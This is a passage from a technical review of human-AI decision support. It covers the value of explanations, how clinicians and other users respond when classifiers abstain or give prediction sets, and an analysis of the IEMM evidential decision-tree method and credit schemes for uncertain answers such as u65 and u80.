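The theoretic value is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has the patient's measurements and the classifier's prediction, because it is computed from them. It can help only people who can't extract everything from the raw evidence. To compare explanations, one can calculate how much the ideal agent gains from each explanation alone. If the measurements in the example supported no better decisions than the classifier's labels do, the theoretic value would be 0.12, and the cautious tree alone would supply 0.09 of it.

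### What the demonstrations found

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people classified texts with AI help. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one experiment and whether book or beer reviews were positive in the other. The behavioural values below are changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Explanation | Fake hotel reviews | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
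|---|---|---|---|
| Important words highlighted | 10 (7 to 13) | | |
| Two similar reviews | 8 (4 to 11) | | |
| Random words highlighted | 7 (3 to 10) | | |
| Reasons for the likelier label | | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Reasons for both labels | | 0 (−1 to 1) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| One or both, chosen case by case | | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Reasons written by experts | | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

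People are poor at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left a lot of room for explanations to help. For book and beer reviews, nearly all the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, so the framework would have predicted the poor results before the experiment. Random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points, so most of the gain from the real highlights on hotel reviews may have had little to do with which words they marked.

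The other two demonstrations used automated decisions instead of people's. In the medical one, the theoretic value was about 0.12, a quarter of the utility achievable without evidence, but the "doctors'" decisions came from a set of rules applied to radiology reports. In the other, the language model Qwen3-14B used descriptions of a model's most important internal features to judge whether that model's training data had included toxic comments. The theoretic value stopped rising after three features, while the measured gain in accuracy kept growing, from 2 points with three features to 4 points with five.

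If the framework is right, designing an explanation around the decision should help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that one such explanation improved performance over an existing method. The explanation measures the value of information by what it reveals about the state that matters for the decision, not just about the AI's prediction.

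### How people respond when a classifier abstains

The worked example assumes that a doctor responds sensibly to doubt. Simulations of abstaining classifiers usually make a similar assumption, that people who are told the classifier abstained decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this second assumption in a pre-registered experiment with 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one group saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. The other group saw the same scores, except that a message that the model "defers to you" replaced every wrong score and a few correct ones. The table covers only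 the conditions whose scores the system would withhold.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought needless treatment back to its original level, but missed treatment stayed about 11 points higher than without AI. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. A hospital that gives "uncertain" answers high credit in order to avoid missed treatments could therefore end up with more of them.

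The effect may depend on how much the AI withholds. An earlier experiment with wildlife photographs, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), varied whether people saw the AI's prediction, its decision to defer, both or neither. According to Jabbour and colleagues, deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions in that experiment. Each photograph had only one prediction to withhold, whereas the clinicians saw scores for only some conditions.

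Abstaining can also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two. The 30% who rated their own expertise highest accepted that advice 53% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38% of the time if it had not. The rest accepted it 68% and 73% of the time respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained.

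The abstentions in this experiment were random, and the advice was always sound, so the result doesn't show that abstaining on uncertain cases helps. It does suggest that a tree that sometimes gives no definite answer may keep confident readers' attention for longer.

Definite answers have a downside too. In the fourth study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 876 participants, people who saw AI advice were much less willing to suspend judgement. They were also less accurate than people without advice, by 20 points when nothing was at stake and by about 13 points when something was. An unnecessary "low" in a tree could discourage doubt in the same way.

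### How people use sets of labels

A set of labels doesn't determine which action to take. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to use one. A doctor given the label "low or high" might treat the two classes as equally likely, or choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. With the utilities in the example, both methods lead to a second test. A doctor who already believes that only 5% of patients are high risk might learn nothing from the label and send the patient home.

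*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered trial with 450 people and three tasks, in which they recognised objects, identified emotions in comments, or classified names. Some people got no help, some always saw three candidate labels, and some saw conformal sets of varying size. The two kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three labels in every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people with three labels and 67% for the model alone. The advantage was largest when the conformal set held a single label, which means much of the benefit came from showing people when the model was confident.

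Larger sets had mixed effects in a pre-registered experiment with 600 people by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Participants chose among 1,000 labels for each image. On heavily distorted images that the model still found easy, they were right 80% of the time with conformal sets and 90% with the model's single best guess. On hard distorted images, the results depended on the size of the sets:

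| Average set size | No prediction | Best guess | Ten best guesses | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The conformal sets contained the true label for 90% of these images, but people often failed to find it. Showing sets of 91 labels did no better than showing nothing, although it prevented the damage that wrong guesses caused.

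One response is to make people choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) found in a large experiment that this led to better results than letting them choose freely. But the set sometimes excludes the right answer when a person would have chosen it alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to limit how often that happens, and finds that a stricter limit lowers accuracy somewhat. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) restricts which actions people can take rather than which labels they can choose. This fits the fourth view more closely, but the paper's only experiment with people used a toy wildfire game.

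None of these experiments gave people a surrogate tree with doubt regions. The closest conditions are those in the book and beer experiment that showed reasons for both labels, either always or in selected cases, and they did not improve decisions. But those tasks left little room for improvement, and participants had no option like a second test. Also, a prediction set covers only one patient, whereas a doctor can use a doubt region to see in advance which kinds of patient will get an uncertain answer.

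### When nobody knows how people will use the explanation

Developers often publish an explanation before they know who will use it. Doctors, insurers and regulators may all read the same tree, and their possible actions and utilities differ, but developers can measure fidelity without knowing them.

Guo and colleagues answer that one can compare explanations across every possible utility function. With two possible conditions, one only needs to check decisions between two actions. Each such decision has a threshold probability at which the better action changes. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as good under every utility function. The cautious tree does at least as well as the firm tree at every threshold.

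Many pairs of trees have no such winner. Suppose an alarmist tree labels the 20 doubtful patients "high" instead of "low", and no second test is available. The doctor then sends ten high-risk patients home if she follows the firm tree, and treats ten low-risk patients if she follows the alarmist one. Somebody still has to judge which of these errors is worse to decide which tree is better.

Guo and colleagues also propose to score an explanation by its value at the least favourable threshold. That value is often zero if every threshold is allowed. For example, if a doctor would treat any patient with even a one in a million chance of being high risk, evidence that never brings the chance below 1% can't change the decision. An analyst therefore has to choose a realistic range of thresholds, such as 5% to 30%. This requires a judgement about the users, but it is much easier than setting an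 exact utility for every mistake.

The comparison also assumes ideal readers. The doctor who takes every label at face value can do better with the firm tree if tests are costly, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians responded to doubt in a way that this kind of calculation would not have predicted. Calculating the theoretical value of explanations can rule out those with little to offer, but only an experiment with the intended readers can show whether the rest help.

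## Whether the caution weight changes explanations as intended

The published experiments with IEMM, the algorithm that builds a tree by minimising utility-weighted mistakes, tested two narrow predictions and involved no readers. The first is that a higher caution weight λ gives doubt labels to more of the input space. The second is that a tree built with a given λ scores best on the utility function for that λ. Lopes de Souza and colleagues built trees with λ at minus infinity, −1, 0, 1 and plus infinity, and scored each tree on all five utility functions.

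### Three clusterings and three sets of photographs

Three of the six tests used evidential clusterings of synthetic data with two measurements, x and y. The easiest has 200 points in two groups and allows all three labels. The other two use the same 300 points in three groups. One allows all seven labels, and the other allows only the single groups and "group 1, 2 or 3".

The other three tests used photographs labelled by the public: Credal Bird-2 (two classes of bird), Credal Dog-2 (two breeds of dog) and Credal Dog-4 (four breeds). *Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values* (2022) describes how researchers collect such labels. In two of its six campaigns, contributors had to choose a single bird. In the other four, they could name several if they hesitated, and in two of those the organisers then asked them to narrow or widen their first answer. The researchers turn these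 answers into mass functions. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) describes Dog-2 as 200 pictures of Brittanys and Beagles with 42 measurements each, and calls datasets of this kind "very noisy". Dog-4 has 400 pictures with 47 measurements each (Hoarau, Thierry and colleagues, *Credal Dog-4*, 2023).

The photograph tests have no classifier to explain, because the masses come from people. A tree fitted to those masses describes how people's answers relate to the measurements. This is a fair test of what λ does, but it doesn't show that IEMM can explain a complex model. IEMM also needs centres, which crowdsourced answers don't supply, and the paper doesn't explain where the centres came from.

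### How far the doubt region moves

The effect of λ is easiest to see in the clustering with a single doubt label, which produced the four-line tree shown earlier. The doubt region is a strip with limits on x and an upper limit on y.

| λ | Range on x | Width | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 4.43 to 4.48 | 0.05 | 4.54 |
| −1 | 4.08 to 4.98 | 0.90 | 4.54 |
| 0 | 3.85 to 5.09 | 1.24 | 4.69 |
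| 1 | 3.68 to 5.28 | 1.60 | 5.39 |
| +∞ | 2.95 to 5.95 | 3.00 | 5.82 |

Each strip contains the one above it, so a point that gets the doubt label at one weight keeps it at every higher weight. At a weight of minus infinity, the strip shrinks to a sliver around the doubt label's centre, which must stay in the doubt label's leaf. At plus infinity, the strip stops growing because each group's centre must also stay in that group's leaf. On this evidence, the weight works as intended.

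However, raising λ to be safe can replace one definite label with another. With λ = 0, a point at x = 3.3 and y = 5 lies above the y limit of 4.69 and gets the label "group 1". With λ = 1, the limit rises to 5.39, so the point lies below it and, because its x is under 3.68, gets the label "group 2". It gets the doubt label only when λ is plus infinity. The label switches because a single threshold on y separates group 1 from everything else. When IEMM raises that threshold to make room for doubt in the middle, the corners on both sides also change group.

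### Which mistakes the weight exchanges

Lopes de Souza and colleagues report only representativeness, but one can work out from their scores how often each kind of mistake occurs. The score at λ = 0 counts exact matches. The score at plus infinity counts exact matches and needless doubt, and the score at minus infinity counts exact matches and needless commitment. Subtraction gives the two milder mistakes, and whatever remains is contradictions. The method works when any two allowed labels are either nested or have no class in common, which is always true with two classes. For the easiest synthetic data, it gives these percentages of the total mass:

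| λ used to build the tree | Exact match | Needless doubt | Needless commitment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 70.1 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 8.4 |
| −1 | 73.7 | 2.5 | 16.4 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 75.1 | 6.1 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| +∞ | 64.9 | 28.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Raising the caution weight from 0 to 1 produces the intended trade-off. It reduces contradictions by 2.4 points and needless commitment by 6.6 points, but increases needless doubt by 12 points. A doctor who considers an unnecessary test a minor problem would accept this, but one with a long waiting list might not.

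The two-class photographs show the same direction but a much less even movement:

| λ used to build the tree | Bird-2: needless doubt | Bird-2: contradiction | Dog-2: needless doubt | Dog-2: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 1.1 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 21.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| +∞ | 27.5 | 1.1 | 28.8 | 5.1 |

On Bird-2, most of the change comes between λ = −1 and λ = 0, which is also where IEMM switches from average loss to forgone utility. On Dog-2, the trees for −1 and 0 have identical scores, and the jump comes between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, needless doubt makes up 21% of the mass on one dataset and 0.5% on the other, so a therapist who has learned what a weight does on one clinic's data can't assume it will do the same elsewhere. The experiments also include no weight between 0 and 1 and no finite weight above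 1, although a user who wants moderate caution would probably choose from those ranges.

The last increase in the caution weight on Dog-2, from 1 to plus infinity, is not worthwhile even for a cautious user. It adds 11 points of needless doubt and slightly raises contradictions. At plus infinity, the utility function gives 0 to both a contradiction and a needless commitment, so replacing the more harmful of the two with the other does not improve IEMM's score. Needless commitment fell from 18.6% to 17.3%, which outweighed the extra contradictions in the score.

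### The 93% figure

According to the paper's abstract, its best explanation was "satisfactory up to 93% of the time". This figure is the plus-infinity tree's score on the easiest data, under the utility function that gives full credit to any label that includes the clustering's. No people were asked to rate the explanations. Of the 93 points, 28 come from labels that include the clustering's but are needlessly uncertain. Judged by exact matches, the same tree scores 0.649, well below the 0.751 of the tree built with λ = 0.

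| Data | Tree for λ = 0, exact match | Tree for λ = +∞, exact match | Tree for λ = +∞, its own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.751 | 0.649 | 0.930 |
| Three groups, seven labels | 0.625 | 0.526 | 0.818 |
| Three groups, four labels | 0.773 | 0.607 | 0.913 |
| Bird-2 | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.864 |
| Dog-2 | 0.654 | 0.489 | 0.776 |
| Dog-4 | 0.415 | 0.237 | 0.601 |

The last column can't be compared with the first, because the two use different measures.

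The low exact-match scores on photographs are also hard to interpret, because no tree can score 1 on a picture whose mass is spread over several labels. The measurements separate the two breeds well. Hoarau and colleagues trained an evidential nearest-neighbour classifier on Dog-2, and its accuracy, averaged over training, was between 91% and 94%, depending on how they chose pictures to label. Much of the IEMM tree's shortfall from 1 may therefore come from people's hesitation, but we can't tell how much without knowing the best achievable score.

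### Is each tree best by its own measure?

Lopes de Souza and colleagues write that trees built for a given λ "consistently achieve the best performance" on the utility function for that λ. The claim holds in 24 of the 30 comparisons (six datasets with five weights each), including seven ties.

The 12 comparisons at the infinite weights all support the claim, but they were the easiest to pass. At plus infinity doubt costs nothing, so a tree with a very large doubt region will almost always come out ahead. At the three finite weights, where the algorithm has to strike a balance, the intended tree was best or tied in 12 of 18 cases. These are the six exceptions:

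| Data | λ | Score of the tree built for this λ | Best score | Tree with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, seven labels | −1 | 0.739 | 0.746 | λ = 0 |
| Three groups, four labels | −1 | 0.800 | 0.804 | λ = 0 |
| Three groups, four labels | 1 | 0.779 | 0.786 | λ = 0 |
| Bird-2 | −1 | 0.668 | 0.670 | λ = 0 |
| Dog-4 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.423 | λ = −1 |
| Dog-4 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.458 | λ = 0 |

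Five of the gaps are below 0.01. On the synthetic data, that is about two points out of 300. Some of the successes are just as narrow, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the exact count of 24 is not strong evidence. The last gap is much larger, at 0.08, or 32 of the 400 pictures.

The exceptions are consistent with the theorem that mistakeness and representativeness rank finished trees in the same order. IEMM greedily picks the split with the lowest mistakeness at each step, which can rule out a better finished tree.

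Half of the exceptions are at λ = −1, and in each of these the tree built with λ = 0 scored higher. This is probably because the measure changes at zero, since average loss tends to push cases into the first finished leaf. Building the λ = −1 trees with forgone utility would show whether this is the cause and would take very little work.

### Why four dog breeds defeat the method

On Dog-4, the tree built for λ = 1 scored lowest of the five trees on the measure it was built for. The probable cause is that IEMM adds up the utilities of labels although a point can receive only one of them. This flaw also appeared in the example of eight points on a line, and it gets worse with more classes.

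Suppose contributors plainly labelled a picture A, one of four breeds. At λ = 1, the label A is worth 1, each of the three pairs that include A is worth 1/2, each of the three triples is worth 1/3, and the label naming all four breeds is worth 1/4. Together, these seven doubt labels are worth 2.75. If a split puts the centre for A on one side and the centres for all seven doubt labels on the other, keeping the picture with A forgoes 2.75, while sending it to the doubt side forgoes only 1. IEMM's weighting therefore favours the doubt side for this picture, even though the best single label there is worth only 1/2.

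With two classes, only one doubt label includes A. It is worth 1/2, which is too little to turn the picture away from A. With three classes and all seven labels, the doubt labels that include A are worth 1.33 in total, which is enough to turn it away. The scores fit this pattern. The λ = 1 tree was best or tied on its own measure in all three two-class datasets. With three classes and seven labels, it was still best, but by only 0.003 over the plus-infinity tree, and the two trees' other scores differed by no more than about 0.02. A natural fix would be to judge each side of a split by the best label still available there instead of by the sum.

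The other Dog-4 trees were also weak, and none matched more than 42.3% of the mass exactly. Even under the most lenient measure, the plus-infinity tree scored only 0.601, so its labels left out a possible breed for 40% of the mass. With four breeds, labels can also partly overlap, as "A or B" and "B or C" do, and these partial overlaps can't be separated from contradictions by subtraction. Together, partial overlaps and contradictions make up 25% of the mass at minus infinity, 22% at 0 and 21% at plus infinity. From 0 to plus infinity, needless doubt tripled from 12% to 36%, while this combined share barely fell.

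The limit of one leaf per label must contribute. If all 15 labels are allowed, the tree has 15 leaves for 400 pictures, an average of about 27 per leaf. Each breed then gets a single box in a space of 47 measurements.

### Arm use after a stroke

In June 2026, Lopes de Souza and colleagues presented their application to stroke rehabilitation at a conference in Maastricht. Therapists want to know how much patients use each arm at home, but raw signals from wrist sensors are hard to interpret. The researchers therefore turned each five-minute window of signals into a few clinically meaningful measurements of functional arm use.

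They tried evidential c-means with an IEMM tree, and also k-means (an ordinary clustering method) followed by readable rules whose conclusions are mass functions. K-means puts every window in exactly one group, so any doubt in that version must come from the rules. With evidential c-means and the IEMM tree, doubt can come from the clustering, the tree or both.

Patients also kept logs of their activities, which the researchers combined with the groups to produce a profile of arm use for each activity. Suppose a patient logged 12 windows as cooking, and the system labels six of them "both arms active", two "weaker arm idle" and four as one or the other. A therapist could see that the patient often uses the weaker arm when cooking and that a third of the windows are undecided, which could help in choosing exercises. The therapist still wouldn't know whether the doubt came from ambiguous movements,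 a coarse tree or an inaccurate log.

The abstract reports "clinically interpretable insights" from real patient data, but it doesn't give the number of patients, any representativeness scores or any value of λ. It also doesn't mention which version worked better or whether therapists used the profiles. The reported result is evidence that the method can run on clinical recordings, but it doesn't show whether the caution weight suits the people who set it.

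### Comparisons that are still needed

Lopes de Souza and colleagues calculate representativeness on the same cases that IEMM uses to build the tree, and they report no scores for new cases. This matters little for the easiest synthetic data, where the tree contains only two questions about two measurements. A Dog-4 tree with 15 leaves contains 14 questions, each of which can use any of 47 measurements. Some of those questions will fit chance patterns in the 400 pictures, so the tree's scores would probably be even lower on new pictures.

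The experiments also compare IEMM only with itself at other weights, not with existing alternatives. Hoarau and colleagues list evidential decision trees from as early as 2000, along with evidential random forests. *Decision tree classifiers for evidential attribute values and class labels* develops trees for data with uncertain measurements and labels. *DTEC* builds a decision tree into the evidential clustering itself, to make the groups easier to interpret without a separate explanation. The developers of the IEMM package on PyPI credit an existing evidential tree program, Conflict EDT, for some of their code, so at least one alternative was already available to them.

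Comparison with a simpler baseline would be even more informative. An analyst could build one tree with λ = 0 and only relabel its leaves for each user's λ. If these trees scored as well as IEMM's, λ would not need to influence the splits. The user could then change λ without moving any boundary, and no point could switch groups because a threshold moved to account for uncertainty elsewhere.

A test with users can be small. *How to evaluate fuzzy linguistic summaries and fuzzy association rules* describes a pilot study of automatically written explanations of how psychiatric patients' voices change. In the study, 75% of respondents agreed that the explanations addressed important aspects of the clinical problem, and 91.7% agreed that further explanations would help psychiatrists in daily care. Respondents were more critical of the explanations' clarity and of the evidence behind them. Such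 opinions reveal problems that can't be found by measuring representativeness, though they don't show that care improves. For IEMM, researchers could show therapists two trees for the same patient, one built with λ at 0 and the other with λ at 1, and record which exercises the therapists plan from each.

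## How much credit an answer of "uncertain" should earn

When λ is plus infinity, an explanation can get a perfect score of 1 by labelling every case "uncertain". The best score that Lopes de Souza and colleagues published is 0.930. Nothing in the score rules out this empty explanation. IEMM avoids it only because every label, including the labels for single groups, must have its own leaf.

At finite weights, the empty explanation gets partial credit. With two groups, let c be the average mass that the clustering puts on doubt. The empty explanation, "group 1 or 2", earns full credit for that mass and 2^(−1/λ) for the rest, so at λ = 1 it scores (1 + c)/2. On the easiest synthetic data, the tree built for λ = 1 scored 0.812, which the empty explanation beats only if c is above 0.623. The published tables don't give c, but they imply that it is at least 0.214, because one of the trees names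 a single group where the clustering has 21.4% of the total mass on doubt. The last column below uses that minimum, and a larger c would raise its values.

| λ | Credit for needless doubt | Best of the five published trees | Empty explanation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.812 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.849 | 0.770 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| +∞ | 1 | 0.930 | 1 |

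Above a weight of about 4.7, the empty explanation beats all five trees, whatever c is.

The same thing happens with predictions. In *Making Set-Valued Predictions in Evidential Classification*, Ma and Denœux (2019) tested six decision rules on a dataset with three classes and varied the credit for predicting more than one class. When a pair containing the true class earned little more than a random guess between the two would, the rules returned a single class almost every time and scored about 0.92. As the credit rose, the score dipped to about 0.90 and then climbed to exactly 1, where none of the rules returned a single class.

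This makes a figure like 0.930 hard to interpret alone, so an analyst should print the empty explanation's score beside it. The scoring isn't necessarily at fault, because if an unnecessary test costs almost nothing, a doctor can test everyone and hardly needs an explanation.

### Why a correct pair is worth at least a half

Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, tried to derive the credit instead of choosing it. A credal classifier is one that may name several classes, and they compare its answers with the truth. They treat classifiers as gamblers who bet against a bookmaker called House. House pays 1 for a correct single class and nothing for a wrong one, and it takes no other bets. The question is what House should pay a classifier that answers "A or B". The derivation rests on five assumptions:

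- The classifier cares only about its average winnings.
- House cares only about its average losses.
- If forced to name one class, the classifier will bet on any class in its answer and on none outside it.
- Every bet repeats for ever.
- House may assume any proportions of the classes among the cases where the answer contains the truth.

Suppose the classifier turns "A or B" into single bets by betting on A 70% of the time and on B the rest. If House assumes that the truth is always B, the classifier wins only 30% of its bets. If it bets on each class half the time, it wins half its bets however often each class is the truth, and no other split guarantees as much. With k classes, the class it bets on least gets at most 1/k of the bets, so the classifier can guarantee itself at most 1/k. By the minimax theorem, House can also keep it from winning more than 1/k. Both sides should therefore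 accept a score called discounted accuracy, which pays 1/k for a correct answer that names k classes and nothing for an incorrect one.

The last assumption matters most, because it makes discounted accuracy score a pair as if the classifier knew nothing about which of the two classes is more likely. If the truth is A in 80% of the cases where the classifier answers "A or B", it could win an average of 0.8 per bet by always betting on A. A classifier that always picks one class from the pair will score higher than one that answers with the pair if its guesses are even slightly better than chance. Zaffalon and colleagues concede that discounted accuracy is probably the harshest of the reasonable ways to score a credal classifier.

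The average credit of a set's members is also a sensible minimum for the set. Ma and Denœux point out that if a set earns less than this, picking one of its members at random is always better. A λ below 1 gives less than this minimum wherever the classifier names a single class.

### Two physicians

Zaffalon and colleagues illustrate a limitation of discounted accuracy with an example of two physicians. One always lists every possible disease, while the other always names a single disease but, according to the records, does no better than random guessing. With n possible diseases, both have a discounted accuracy of 1/n.

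Most people would prefer a physician who lists every possible disease to one who guesses and sends most patients to be treated for the wrong disease. The physician who lists everything knows nothing useful but doesn't pretend otherwise, so the patient knows to go elsewhere. Zaffalon and colleagues write that this physician "delivers what he promises", and that how much that is worth is subjective.

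They express it as risk aversion. The lister earns 1/n every time, while the guesser earns 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. The averages are equal, but the guesser's results vary. Anyone whose utility function is strictly concave, so that each further gain adds less utility than the one before, prefers the steady 1/n. With two diseases, if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, only the utility of a correct pair remains to be set, and risk aversion puts it above 0.5.

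Zaffalon and colleagues thought values from 0.6 to 0.8 were reasonable and used 0.65. In support, they noted that the F1 measure, a standard score in information retrieval, rates a classifier that always answers "A or B" as highly as one that names a single class and is right 66% of the time. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) put the range at 0.65 to 0.80, and its two ends became the scores u65 and u80. The usual reference for these scores is *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012), the journal version of the betting argument.

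Both numbers are judgments about what seems reasonable, and neither comes from asking people who use classifiers. The choice between them can affect how methods compare. For example, the rule learner that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez built led the naive credal classifier by more on u80 than on u65.

The exact amount of credit doesn't matter when a credal classifier and an ordinary one have the same discounted accuracy. Zaffalon and colleagues show that every risk-averse user should then prefer the credal one. With two classes, if two credal classifiers have the same discounted accuracy, risk-averse users should prefer the one that answers "A or B" more often. With three or more classes this rule can fail, because a classifier that names more classes on average can also have more variable results.

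### Naive Bayes and its cautious version

Zaffalon and colleagues compared two classifiers, naive Bayes and the naive credal classifier, on two-class problems to see how much the credit matters in practice. Naive Bayes treats the measurements as independent of one another within each class. It needs prior probabilities, which represent beliefs held before seeing the data. The naive credal classifier uses a set of priors and names both classes if the more likely class depends on which prior is used.

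When the credal version predicts a single class, naive Bayes predicts the same one, so their scores can differ only on cases where the credal version predicts more than one. The credal version scores higher if the credit for a correct pair is higher than the accuracy of naive Bayes on those cases. The table shows results on a dataset of chess endgames, averaged over 100 training sets of each size.

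| Training cases | Share of test cases where the credal version names both classes | Accuracy of naive Bayes on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 20 | 71% | 64% |
| 50 | 40% | 62% |
| 100 | 22% | 60% |
| 150 | 15% | 59% |

With a credit of 0.65, the credal version is ahead or level in every row. With 0.60, naive Bayes is ahead or level in all but the first and last. So a difference of 0.05, well within the range that Zaffalon and colleagues call reasonable, decides which classifier looks better. With a credit of 0.80, the credal version wins easily. The drawback is that in the first row, after seeing five examples, it would score about 0.80 by answering "either" 98% of the time.

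In tests on artificial data, the credal version's doubt became better targeted as the training set grew. With 25 training cases, it named both classes for 20% of cases, and naive Bayes was right on 64% of those. With 100 training cases, it named both for only 4%, and naive Bayes was right on 54% of those, which is close to chance. At a credit of 0.65, the credal version scores only about 0.002 and 0.004 higher than naive Bayes, because its doubt was poorly targeted with 25 training cases and rare with 100.

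### One patient or a thousand

The case for extra credit rests on the guesser's bad luck, and luck evens out. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who makes many trades a day and cares about the total. They calculate how much better off the lister is than the guesser if utility depends on total winnings over m cases. For the utility function log(1 + winnings) and two classes, their approximation gives:

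| Number of cases | Advantage of always answering "A or B" over guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.005 |

With n classes, the advantage peaks at n cases and then shrinks towards zero. With an exponential utility function, it peaks at n/a cases, where a is the user's degree of risk aversion, so the decline starts earlier for more risk-averse users.

This weakens the argument for anyone who judges a tree by its total over thousands of patients. A hospital administrator who counts only correct labels should give a pair little more than 0.5. The patients can reply that they each get one diagnosis, and that someone else's good luck doesn't make up for their own bad luck. Representativeness is consistent with the patients' view, because it applies the utility function to each case before averaging.

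A better reason for giving "uncertain" more than half credit is that people can act on it. In the example with the firm and cautious trees, a second test had a utility of 0.85, because it revealed the patient's true risk at a modest cost. That benefit is just as large for the thousandth patient as for the first. The hospital can also check that utility against the price of the test and the harm of a wrong treatment, which is easier than asking doctors how much they dislike variability.

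### What u65 and u80 mean for λ

The caution weight can be converted to these scores, although neither the IEMM paper nor the betting papers do so. When the classifier names one class and the tree names two, including that one, the tree earns 2^(−1/λ). Setting this equal to a chosen credit and solving for λ gives:

| Credit for a correct pair | Where it comes from | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | discounted accuracy | 1 |
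| 0.65 | u65 | 1.61 |
| 0.80 | u80 | 3.11 |
| 0.85 | the second test in the example | 4.3 |

The introductory example of the IEMM package uses λ = 1, which gives a credit of 1/k for any number of classes. This is the harsh minimum from the betting argument. The values that later researchers treat as standard lie between 1.6 and 3.1, and the published IEMM experiments include no weight in that range.

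On the easiest synthetic data, a credit of 0.85 would give the empty explanation a score of at least 0.882 and the best of the five published trees a score of 0.888. If a second test were good enough to justify that credit, giving it to everyone would be nearly as useful as following the tree.

The betting argument only partly applies to explanations. A credal classifier answers "A or B" when it can't determine which is true, and the physician who lists every disease earns extra credit for acknowledging the same kind of uncertainty. A tree is supposed to describe the classifier, so an unnecessary "low or high" misdescribes it. The case for a credit well above one half is therefore weaker for a tree than for a classifier, unless the reader will act on the tree's label without looking at the classifier's.

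### Labels with three or more classes

A single number is enough to set the credit for "uncertain" when there are only two classes. Problems with more classes also need a formula that extends the credit for a two-class answer to answers that include more classes, and researchers have proposed several.

Yang, Destercke and Masson (2017), in *The Costs of Indeterminacy*, set out properties that the cost of an imprecise answer could or should have when some errors are worse than others, and proposed a general formula. The figures that Ma and Denœux print for this method fit a power mean, which raises the reward for each class in the answer to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. If the right class earns 1 and every wrong class earns 0, an answer of k classes that includes the right one earns k^(−1/p), which is the IEMM formula with p in place of λ.

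Ma and Denœux rank the rewards of the classes in the answer and take a weighted average that favours the higher ones. The user controls how strongly with a "tolerance of imprecision", γ, which runs from 0.5 (a plain average) to 1 (only the best reward counts). The method uses the most even weights that fit γ. If the correct class earns 1 and any other class earns 0, an answer of two classes that includes the correct one earns γ.

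Lopes de Souza and colleagues use a third formula in their procedure for learning a user's preferences. It gives a correct answer with k classes a credit of θ/k − (θ − 1)/k². A correct answer with two classes therefore earns (θ + 1)/4, so θ is 1.6 for u65 and 2.2 for u80.

One can set the three formulas to agree on pairs and compare the credit they give to wider answers that contain the right class:

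| Formula | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted accuracy | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| θ = 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| γ = 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
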